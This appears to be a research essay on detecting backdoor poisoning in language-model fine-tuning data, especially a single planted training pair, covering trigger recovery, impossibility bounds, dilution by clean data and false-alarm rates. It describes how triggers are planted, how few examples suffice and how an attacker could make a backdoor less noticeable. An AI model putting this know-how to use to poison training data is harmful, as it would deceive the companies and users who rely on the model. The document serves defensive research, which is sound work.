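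Each poisoned training set contained 10, 30 or 50 planted examples among 1,000 clean ones. The method identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and wrongly flagged 1 of 30 clean models. It identified 45 of the 53 attacks that succeeded at least 60% of the time.

The method would miss the copper teapot backdoor because its test prompts don't contain the phrase. It could catch an attack with no trigger phrase, such as one meant to make the model mention Tarrowby compost in every gardening answer. If a single pair achieved this, the repeated word would be "Tarrowby", and a text search for it would find that pair.

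A varied dataset can hide the affected task, because ordinary fine-tuning changes the model's behavior on many tasks at once. When Sun and colleagues spread the clean examples over 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, the method identified the right task for at most 2 of 12 models. With ordinary chat data, which is closer to the copper teapot dataset, it identified the right task for 8 of 12.

### Strength matters more than numbers

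All of these methods examine the model, so the number of planted examples affects detection only through what the model learned from them. When Sun and colleagues specified which task to examine, their method detected 15 of 36 attacks with 10 planted examples and 25 of 36 with 50. The choice of task made a larger difference, even though every task had the same mix of planted-example counts. The method detected 31 of 36 attacks on verse but only 5 of 36 on long narratives, where few attacks worked. Detection and attack success are partly linked by definition, because both use a 60% threshold.

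*ToxScreen* shows a similar pattern. The attack that makes a model write negatively succeeded at least 71% of the time on four of the six models, but no more than 8% of the time on the other two. When a trigger has almost no effect on a model, it can't be distinguished from thousands of other tokens.

A single pair that creates a strong backdoor should therefore be about as easy to detect in the model as a group of pairs that creates an equally strong one. A company could also try to strengthen the backdoor in a disposable test model by training that model for more epochs or at a higher learning rate. It could then look for triggers in the test model and train the model it releases more gently.

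### From the trigger back to the pair

A defender who knows the trigger can search for it and find the planted pair, even if only one pair contains it. A search for "copper teapot morning" returns a single result. Searching for "teapot" may also work, since few prompts mention one, but "morning" or "pls" would return many clean pairs.

The text search fails when the recovered trigger differs from the planted wording. For its Biden attack, *ToxScreen* trained models on phrases such as "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", then tested them with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the data. On one model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. A defender who recovered "Barack Obama" and searched for it would find no planted example. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words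 other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor. If the trigger is a style of slang, the defender has no particular phrase to search for.

The defender can instead use embeddings to find the prompts closest in meaning to the recovered trigger. This might return 200 pairs about politicians, nearly all of them clean. The defender can then run a halving search on these pairs, because the recovered trigger can be used to set off the backdoor on demand. Narrowing 200 suspects to one would take eight rounds, and if the planted pair was not among them, the defender could start again with all 10,000.

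## Whether an example can be judged apart from the rest of the dataset

Methods that score one example at a time assume that a planted pair contains evidence that it was planted, but it may not. A trigger can look exactly like a rare feature of honest data, so that nothing in the pair marks it as planted. This is a serious problem when there is only one planted pair. In some experiments, planted examples also had little effect by themselves but created a strong backdoor once researchers added clean data. This effect has only appeared in language models with about a hundred or more planted examples.

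### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They kept the original labels, so each altered photograph was a fairly realistic picture of a cat in a hat, correctly labelled "cat". A model trained on these images was more likely to predict "cat" when other pictures contained a hat.

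They also found a trigger in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model answer "tennis ball". Earlier researchers had found that antlers do the same for "deer" in CIFAR-10.

From these cases they argue that detection without assumptions is impossible. A trigger is a feature of the input that the model has learned to connect with an output, and clean datasets contain rare features of the same kind. A detector that knows nothing about either the clean data or the attack has no basis for flagging the hats but not the tennis balls. Classical statistics can identify bad data points because it assumes the good ones follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

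Every detector that works must therefore assume something about the data. Clustering, for example, assumes that planted examples have unusual embeddings, and Levine and Feizi's voting scheme works well only if the features that matter are common enough for models to learn them after the data is split.

Language models also have triggers that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts of most known backdoor attacks in cleanly trained models, including text models, and *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) studies these natural backdoors in code models.

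The argument is weaker for text in one respect, because a language model can estimate how probable a sentence is, which tells a defender something about what clean text looks like. That helps with "copper teapot morning", but not with the long weekend pair, which an honest gardener could have written word for word. A detector that uses only the data would get the same input whether an attacker or a gardener wrote the pair, so it would have to return the same result. Only outside information, such as a record of who submitted the pair, could distinguish the two cases.

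A company may not need to distinguish a planted example from an honest version of it. If the honest version also taught the model to advertise Tarrowby before long weekends, the company would probably want to remove it too. Khaddaj and colleagues similarly argue that if some natural feature would be a more effective trigger than the attacker's, there is no reason for a defence to remove the attacker's first.

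### Eleven odd pairs instead of ten

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, put limits on how well any detector can do. Their detector has to decide whether a dataset is clean or contains planted examples, when both are equally likely. Even if it knows exactly how clean and planted examples are distributed, its error rate is at least

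½ − (γN/2) · TV

N is the number of examples and γ is the chance that each one is planted, so γN is the expected number of planted examples. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if planted and clean examples follow the same distribution and 1 if no text could come from both distributions. With one expected planted example, the limit is (1 − TV)/2. With 50 expected planted examples, the formula gives a useful limit only if TV is below 0.02.

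Finding one example can be much harder than this limit suggests. Suppose one clean pair in 1,000 recommends an obscure brand just as the long weekend pair does. TV is then 0.999, and the formula would allow an error rate as low as 0.05%. But a clean dataset of 10,000 pairs would contain about ten of these recommendations, give or take three, and the planted pair adds only one more. The best possible detector could only count them, and it would be wrong about 44% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 50 planted pairs, the count would be around 60 and the detector would almost never be wrong.

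Pichler and colleagues also consider a detector that knows the clean distribution but not the attack. They prove that if the number of possible examples is unlimited, every such detector has some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than guessing. If the number is finite, the detector needs a dataset whose size grows with that number. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, it would need more than 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images to reach an error rate of 10%. By the same formula, it would need more than 10²³³ examples for texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

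These are worst-case results, and Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection can work in specific settings if the detector assumes something about the attacker. The results also concern a yes-or-no question about the whole dataset, which a company doesn't have to answer before reading its 100 most suspicious pairs. In the illustration, it could read all eleven recommendations in a few minutes and remove them all.

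### The strongest feature in the data

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, they take an example with some feature and ask how confidently a model gives that example's label after training on k other examples with the same feature. Call the average answer g(k). The feature's strength is the gain from one more example:

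s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A model learns much more about a rare dog breed from one more photograph of it than it learns about grass from one more photograph with grass in it. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature shared by the same number of examples. The justification is that if the backdoor works, g must be low with no planted examples and high with all of them, so it has to rise steeply somewhere in between.

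To apply this, they trained 100,000 small models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, each usually half the data, which took about a day on 16 V100 GPUs. They then estimated how much each training image helps the model label every other image, and searched for groups of images that help one another most. They tested eight attacks with between 750 and 5,000 planted images, whose success rates ranged from 16% to 99%. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of the data, or 20% in one test, brought every rate below 4%.

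Neither g(1) nor the strength is defined when the dataset has only one planted example. The quantity g(k) is always measured on an example left out of the training data, so g(1) would require a second planted example to test on. The proof behind the method doesn't cover this case either, because it requires an average of at least one planted example per random subset. When each subset is half the data, the whole dataset must contain at least two. In practice, the search starts with groups of ten.

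A defender could put the tested example back in the training data. With a group size of one, Khaddaj and colleagues' formula then gives the example's effect on itself minus the average effect of the other examples on it. This is essentially self-influence, so the defender would be assuming that the planted pair has the highest self-influence in the dataset.

It is doubtful that an example can be judged apart from the rest of the dataset when the dataset has many rare examples. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* found that about 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3 out of 1. It also found 1,462 test images that depended heavily on at least one memorised training image, and 1,298 of them depended on just one. According to the theory it was testing, a training example that is the only one of a rare kind is especially hard to tell from an outlier or a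 labelling error. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that a later study supported the theory for language.

The 32% figure may not hold in other settings. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) measured how much training on a text lowered a language model's loss on it. Most texts scored close to zero, with a tail of high scores in English and Italian. Meeus and colleagues found much higher scores for their unique records, so the share of high scorers probably depends a lot on the data and the training.

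Another repair, measuring strength on new prompts, would make the assumption quite plausible but would require the defender to know the trigger already. If the copper teapot pair creates a working backdoor, adding that one pair changes the model's answers on unrelated topics whenever the phrase appears, which few clean pairs could do. To measure that change, the defender has to put the phrase in the new prompts, and a defender who knows the phrase can search the dataset for it instead.

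### Clean data can switch a backdoor on

The experiments by Clarke and colleagues raise a different difficulty. They rely on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of numbers, so the 5,000 planted examples contained no German. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on these examples and asked it ordinary questions.

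After training on the planted examples alone, the model never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, it answered in German on 72.0% of prompts containing the name Michael. It still answered in English when the prompt had another name or none.

Two other experiments didn't involve subliminal learning. In one, the planted examples paired Michael's requests for a bird with names that went out of use after the 19th century, while the clean examples paired other users' requests with current names. Training on the archaic names can make a model respond as if it were the 19th century. The other experiment used a small classifier of handwritten digits, and the planted images had a white patch and the wrong label "7".

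| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Planted examples | Rate without added clean data | Clean examples added | Rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 5,000 | 0% | 100,000 | 72.0% |
| Writes as if in the 19th century (Qwen3-8B) | 600 | 8.1% | 20,000 | 71.9% |
| Labels other digits "7" | 500 | 9.8% | 9,000 | 60.5% |

The bird result is probably somewhat inflated. A language model judged the answers. In runs with a different model, a person checked 220 answers that the judge had counted as 19th-century and found that only 55.5% kept up the persona coherently.

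Extra training doesn't explain the German result. Training on the 5,000 planted examples for as many steps as the full mixture still gave 0%, and training on 100,000 planted examples with no clean ones gave at most 4%. The trigger was also necessary, since German answers disappeared in all nine settings Clarke and colleagues tried when they removed the names from every example.

The kind of clean data also mattered. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data produced no German answers, and general instruction data had no effect in the bird experiment either. In a fourth experiment, on examples of cheating at tasks, it raised the rate of harmful answers from 6.7% to 9.7%, while clean examples of the same kind as the planted ones raised the rate to 15.7%. So the clean data that could matter most for the copper teapot pair are the other gardening questions, which have neither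 the phrase nor the stair.

### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a method that fits a weighted sum to data while penalising large weights. Their model has one feature for the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and one for the trigger. Planted examples have both features and show the trait. If the data contain only planted examples, the regression can't separate the effects of the two features. Clean examples have the task feature but don't show the trait, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation.

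The share of the trait that the fitted model attributes to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of planted and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants a and c measure how strongly the penalty discourages the model from using the task and the trigger. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because a name is a faint feature compared with a whole type of task. Without clean data, the model therefore puts nearly all of the trait down to the task.

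A simpler version shows what happens with one planted example. The numbers here are made up for illustration. Let both features be equally strong, let the clean data match perfectly, and set the penalty to 10. Training then looks for a task weight t and a trigger weight g that minimise

n_p(1 − t − g)² + n_c t² + 10(t² + g²)

The first term is the error on planted examples, which should score 1, and the second is the error on clean examples, which should score 0. At the minimum, t = 10g/(n_c + 10). With no clean data the two weights are equal, and as clean data grow, t shrinks towards zero. The trigger weight is

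g = 1 / (1 + 10/n_p + 10/(10 + n_c))

| Planted examples | No clean examples | 100 clean | 10,000 clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Adding clean data nearly doubles the trigger's weight when there are a hundred planted examples, but hardly changes it when there is only one, because the penalty keeps the weight low however clear the cause is. The constants that Clarke and colleagues use for their illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, are even less favourable to a single planted example, whose trigger share stays below 0.1% with any amount of clean data.

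The result depends on the penalty, however. If the penalty is 0.1 instead of 10, a single planted example moves from 0.48 to 0.91, just as a hundred did before. In regression, training for longer has much the same effect as a smaller penalty, so dilution could still help a single planted example when a company trains for many epochs at a high learning rate.

The model describes language models only roughly. It doesn't include batches, and it can't explain why Gemma, another open model, learned to answer in German from 50,000 planted examples with no clean data.

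### How few planted examples are enough

Clarke and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of planted examples that works. Among 100,000 clean examples, 500 planted ones produced German answers on 21.3% of prompts with the trigger (the average of each run's best result), while 400 produced none. The minimum seemed to depend on batch size. With 500 planted examples, batches of 16 to 64 gave no German answers, and the behaviour appeared more reliably when a batch contained about one planted example on average. A single planted example in a dataset of 10,000 could meet that condition only if one batch held the whole dataset.

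One planted example per batch isn't always necessary, though. In the bird experiment, 100 planted examples in 5,000 clearly affected Qwen3-8B, even though there was only about one planted example for every three batches on average.

More clean data can also weaken an attack that has few planted examples. With 500 planted number lists, the better of two runs reached 24% with 25,000 clean lists but 2% with 200,000. With 100 planted bird names among 20,500 clean ones, Gemma took on the 19th-century persona in 7.7% of answers.

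Other attacks don't need clean data to activate them. Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made little difference. Anthropic (2026) reports the same for backdoors in a classifier that screens for harmful content, where a small, constant number of planted examples was enough regardless of training set size. The backdoor tended to make the classifier easier to fool in general, which testers might notice. An attacker could make this side effect much smaller by adding clean-looking, correctly labelled examples with altered versions of the trigger phrase.

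For a lone planted pair, then, a test in isolation could understate the danger, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Finding the pair without predicting its effect

A detector only has to rank the planted pair above most of the clean ones, which doesn't require predicting what the pair will do. The dilution effect doesn't change the pair's text or its gradient on the base model, so spectral entropy would give the copper teapot pair the same score whether clean data later strengthened or weakened the backdoor.

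This is a good reply when the pair is visibly odd or has an unusual gradient. It is less convincing for the number lists, which look like any others. Clarke and colleagues found traces inside the model. After training on 100,000 planted lists alone, the model answered in English, but its internal state on prompts with the name Michael had shifted towards German about twice as far as on prompts with other names. In the model trained on the mixture, the shift for Michael was about six times larger. A defender who looked only at the answers would have missed the first shift, but measuring it required knowing both the trigger and the target behaviour. A single planted list would presumably leave a much fainter trace, but it would probably also do no harm.

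The reply also doesn't answer Khaddaj and colleagues' argument, because a pair is unusual only in comparison with clean data. In a general instruction dataset, a pair recommending Tarrowby may be the only one in 10,000 that names a brand, but in a garden centre's dataset it could be one of hundreds. Per-example methods don't need other planted examples, but they still depend on what the clean examples look like.

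To test a suspect pair's effect, a defender could mix it with 200 clean gardening pairs that lack its unusual phrases, fine-tune a disposable model on the mix for several epochs, and then try each phrase in questions on other topics. At the speed *AutoBackdoor* reports, one pass over that data would take about a minute on an A100, so testing 100 suspects for ten epochs each would take around 17 hours. The same test on some ordinary clean pairs would show how often a harmless phrase changes the answers.

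## How many false alarms a search for one example produces

Testing 100 suspect pairs by fine-tuning would take less than a day, so a detector that gets the planted pair onto a list of 100 is useful even if the other 99 are clean. Published scores rarely show whether a detector can do this, because most come from datasets in which at least 1% of examples are planted. The same detector produces far more false alarms per planted example when only one example in 10,000 is planted.

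### One planted pair and 100 false alarms

Suppose a detector catches every planted pair and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a dataset with 1,000 planted pairs and 9,000 clean ones, it flags all the planted pairs and 90 clean ones, so its precision is 92%. In the copper teapot dataset, it flags the planted pair and about 100 of the 9,999 clean ones, so its precision is just under 1%.

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, give the general formula:

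precision = rη / (rη + f(1 − η))

where r is the recall, f is the false positive rate and η is the poison rate. With one planted pair in 10,000, a detector with perfect recall needs a false positive rate of 0.01% to reach a precision of 50%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates the problem with a medical test that is 99% accurate and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson argued that software that searches computer logs for break-ins is limited more by false alarms than by missed attacks. The same is true here, since halving the detector's recall would lower its precision from 1% to 0.5%, but cutting its false positive rate by 90% would raise precision to 9%.

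These figures are for a dataset that contains a planted pair. If only one dataset in 100 does, a company that checks every dataset gets about 10,000 false alarms for each planted pair it finds.

### What the published F1 scores imply

*GradSentry* reports F1 scores and recall, which are enough to work out the false positive rate. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling the output of language models, includes the necessary formula. With P planted examples and C clean ones, it is

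F1 = 2r / (2r + f · C/P + 1 − r)

Solving for the false positive rate gives

f = (P/C) · (2r/F1 − r − 1)

In the main tests, recall was 100% and the poison rate was 10%, so r is 1 and P/C is 1/9. On WebQA, the F1 score was 71.50% for BadNets, an attack that inserts rare tokens such as "cf". The false positive rate was therefore (1/9) × (2/0.715 − 2), or about 8.9%. The dataset's counts are consistent with this rate. With 340 planted examples and 3,061 clean ones, 271 false alarms, about 8.9% of the clean examples, would produce exactly the reported F1 score.

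| Dataset | F1 score (BadNets) | False alarms in the test | False alarms per 10,000 clean examples | Precision with one planted example in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 71.50% | 271 of 3,061 | 885 | 0.1% |
| NQ | 97.56% | 25 of 4,500 | 56 | 1.8% |
| CoQA | 99.60% | 4 of 4,500 | 9 | 10% |
| FreebaseQA | 99.80% | 2 of 4,500 | 4 | 18% |

The scores for NQ and FreebaseQA look similar, but the false positive rate was about 12 times as high on NQ. The lowest rates are also uncertain. With two false alarms among 4,500 examples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.005% to 0.16%. Brabec and colleagues point out that a test set must be large enough to measure recall and the false positive rate accurately, though it doesn't have to match the real poison rate. Even a detector with no false alarms on 4,500 clean examples could have a true rate of almost 0.07%. Showing that the rate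 is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean examples.

The conversion also assumes that the false positive rate stays the same when there is no planted group, which is not true for GraCeFul. Its BadNets results imply no false alarms on any of the four datasets, yet it discarded 48% of WebQA when the data were entirely clean, because the smaller cluster then contained only clean examples.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports a similar contrast for an image detector. The detector had no false alarms in five runs on chest X-rays when 28% of the affected class was planted, but it flagged up to 3% of a clean set of ordinary photographs, depending on the random seed. Because the datasets were different, the lack of a planted group may not explain the false alarms.

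### Choosing a cut-off without a second peak

To identify suspicious entropy scores, *GradSentry* places a small bell curve at each example's score and adds the curves together. When 10% of the examples are planted, the total usually has two peaks, one for the clean examples and one at higher scores for the planted examples. The cut-off is the lowest point between them.

A single planted pair contributes one ten-thousandth of the area under the curve. It adds at most a tiny bump, and any clean pair with an isolated score could add a similar one. If the curve has no clear second peak, the method uses a fixed cut-off of 0.7.

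This value may not suit the data or the model, and *GradSentry* calls a universal fixed cut-off "suboptimal". The paper also used the true labels to find the cut-off with the best F1 score in each test. When all of Llama-2-7B's weights were trained, the best cut-off ranged from about 0.75 on NQ to 0.82 on WebQA. On FreebaseQA, it was around 0.70 for the Qwen and Mistral models but often around 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia.

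A fixed cut-off of 0.7 might also flag a large share of the clean pairs in typical instruction data, where responses are longer and the limit that keeps very short answers below the cut-off doesn't apply.

As with clustering, the closest published test to a search for one planted pair uses entirely clean data. *GradSentry* wrongly flagged 10.6% of WebQA, 0.58% of NQ and 0.06% of both CoQA and FreebaseQA. In 10,000 clean pairs, those rates would mean 1,064, 58 and 6 false alarms. These rates are close to those in the table, so this method's false positive rate, unlike GraCeFul's, seems to depend little on whether the data contains a planted group.

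However, the 0.7 cut-off appears to have been chosen after looking at scores from these same datasets. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that tuning a cut-off on the test data makes results look too good. A test on clean data also can't show whether a lone planted pair would score above 0.7.

### Reading from the top of the list

A company can rank all the pairs by score and read the top 100 instead of setting a cut-off. It will then find the planted pair only if that pair ranks in the top 100. The precision of a list of 100 can't exceed 1%, but at a minute per pair, somebody could read it in under two hours, compared with almost 15 hours for 885 pairs.

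F1 scores can favour the wrong detector when only one example is planted. Suppose detector A has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, while detector B has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. A has the higher F1 score at a poison rate of 10% (93% to 75%), but B has the higher score when one pair in 10,000 is planted (10% to 2%). Brabec and colleagues show that the order of two detectors can reverse in this way. A company that has time to read 100 pairs should still choose A, because it is much more likely to catch the planted one.

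Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random planted example scores higher than a random clean one. With 9,999 clean pairs, an AUROC of 0.99 means that the planted pair's average rank is about 101. It could rank first in 99 datasets out of 100 and last in the other, or rank 101st every time. A reviewer who read the top 100 pairs would find it 99% of the time in the first case and never in the second. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) also argues against using averages to evaluate methods that guess whether a model trained on a particular example, and recommends reporting recall at low false positive rates instead.

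Tied scores can make a planted example's rank ambiguous. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, looked for 1,500 deliberately wrong labels among 50,000 photographs. One of their detectors counted how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours had a different label, so it could give only 21 different scores. In one test, 396 images tied for the highest score, and their order in the dataset decided their ranks. A lone planted image among them could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 396th.

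Ranking also has the disadvantage that it always puts 100 pairs in the top 100, even when the whole dataset is clean, whereas a cut-off can return an empty list. The reader also has to recognise the planted pair. Axelsson cites research on power stations and ships which suggests that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. Someone who has just read 60 harmless pairs could easily skim past the long weekend pair. Deleting all 100 unread would avoid this risk, but it would remove 1% of the data, possibly including some of its rarest examples.

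### Two detectors in sequence

A second detector can shorten the list. Suppose each detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and the company investigates only the pairs that both flag. If their errors are independent, the combined recall is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the combined false positive rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. In 10,000 pairs, that gives about one false alarm and a precision of about 45%. Investigating every pair that either detector flags would raise recall to 99% but produce about 199 false alarms.

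Independence is a strong assumption. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives data on a bowel cancer test that patients took twice. Of 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors had been independent, about 11 would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. The correlation between the two results was 0.479.

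If two detectors have the same false positive rate f, and their results on clean pairs have a correlation of ρ, the share of clean pairs that both flag is

f² + ρf(1 − f)

At f = 1%, a correlation of 0.1 raises the number of false alarms from 1 to about 11. A correlation of 0.479 raises it to about 48, so the second detector removes only about half of the first one's false alarms. Two different detectors should be less correlated than the same test taken twice, but rare clean examples can mislead both. For example, the only beekeeping pair in a dataset may have an isolated embedding, an unusual gradient and a high self-influence score.

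According to *FairOD* (2020), outlier detectors look for what is statistically rare, so they flag members of minority groups too often. Judges that read the text can also misjudge specialist material. The auditing agent that Egler and colleagues tested gave a harmless protein dataset high risk scores because it misclassified the contents as false medical information. Using two language-model judges may not help much, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially when both are accurate.

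The second detector should therefore measure something other than rarity. Fine-tuning a disposable model on each suspect is a good candidate. The beekeeping pair may have an unusual gradient, but after fine-tuning on it, adding one of its phrases to a question about tax shouldn't change the model's answer.

### A fair test

A fair test would use many datasets with one planted pair each. With 400 datasets, a recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The planted pairs should range from obvious ones, like the copper teapot pair, to natural ones, like the long weekend pair. The clean data should vary as well, because *GradSentry*'s false positive rate was about 200 times as high on WebQA as on FreebaseQA.

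Each dataset also needs a clean copy in which an ordinary pair of the same length and topic replaces the planted one. If the replacement ranks just as high, the detector is probably responding to length or topic. Some researchers already use similar controls. Hughes and colleagues trained a clean model to match each poisoned configuration, and *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) includes tests on collections with nothing to detect.

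*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) gives a forensic science example of how much such controls can matter. Examiners matching ammunition to guns had a false positive rate of 0.02% when the right gun was always among the options, and 1.5% in a similar study without that guarantee.

The clean data should include pairs similar to the planted one, such as honest recommendations for other brands of compost. Rezaei and Liu studied methods that guess which images a model trained on, and found that false positive rates on images similar to a correctly identified training image could be thousands of times the overall rate. A backdoor detector could also have a low overall false positive rate and still flag every pair that recommends a product.

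Researchers should set review budgets before the test, such as 10 and 100 pairs, and report how often the planted pair falls within each. Picking 100 pairs at random would succeed 1% of the time. They should also retrain the model without the flagged pairs to see how much the deletions degrade it. Dey and Islam also needed retraining to measure protection, because a detector with a higher AUROC sometimes left attack success more than twice as high as one with a lower AUROC. Measuring protection is simpler with one planted pair, since removing it removes the whole attack.

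With *GradSentry*, researchers could score the 9,999 clean pairs once and then score 400 different planted pairs in about 20 seconds or less. Finding out which of the 400 create a working backdoor would take a separate fine-tuning run for each, about two weeks in total on one A100. Those runs are worth the time because a detector might catch the harmless planted pairs and miss the few that work.
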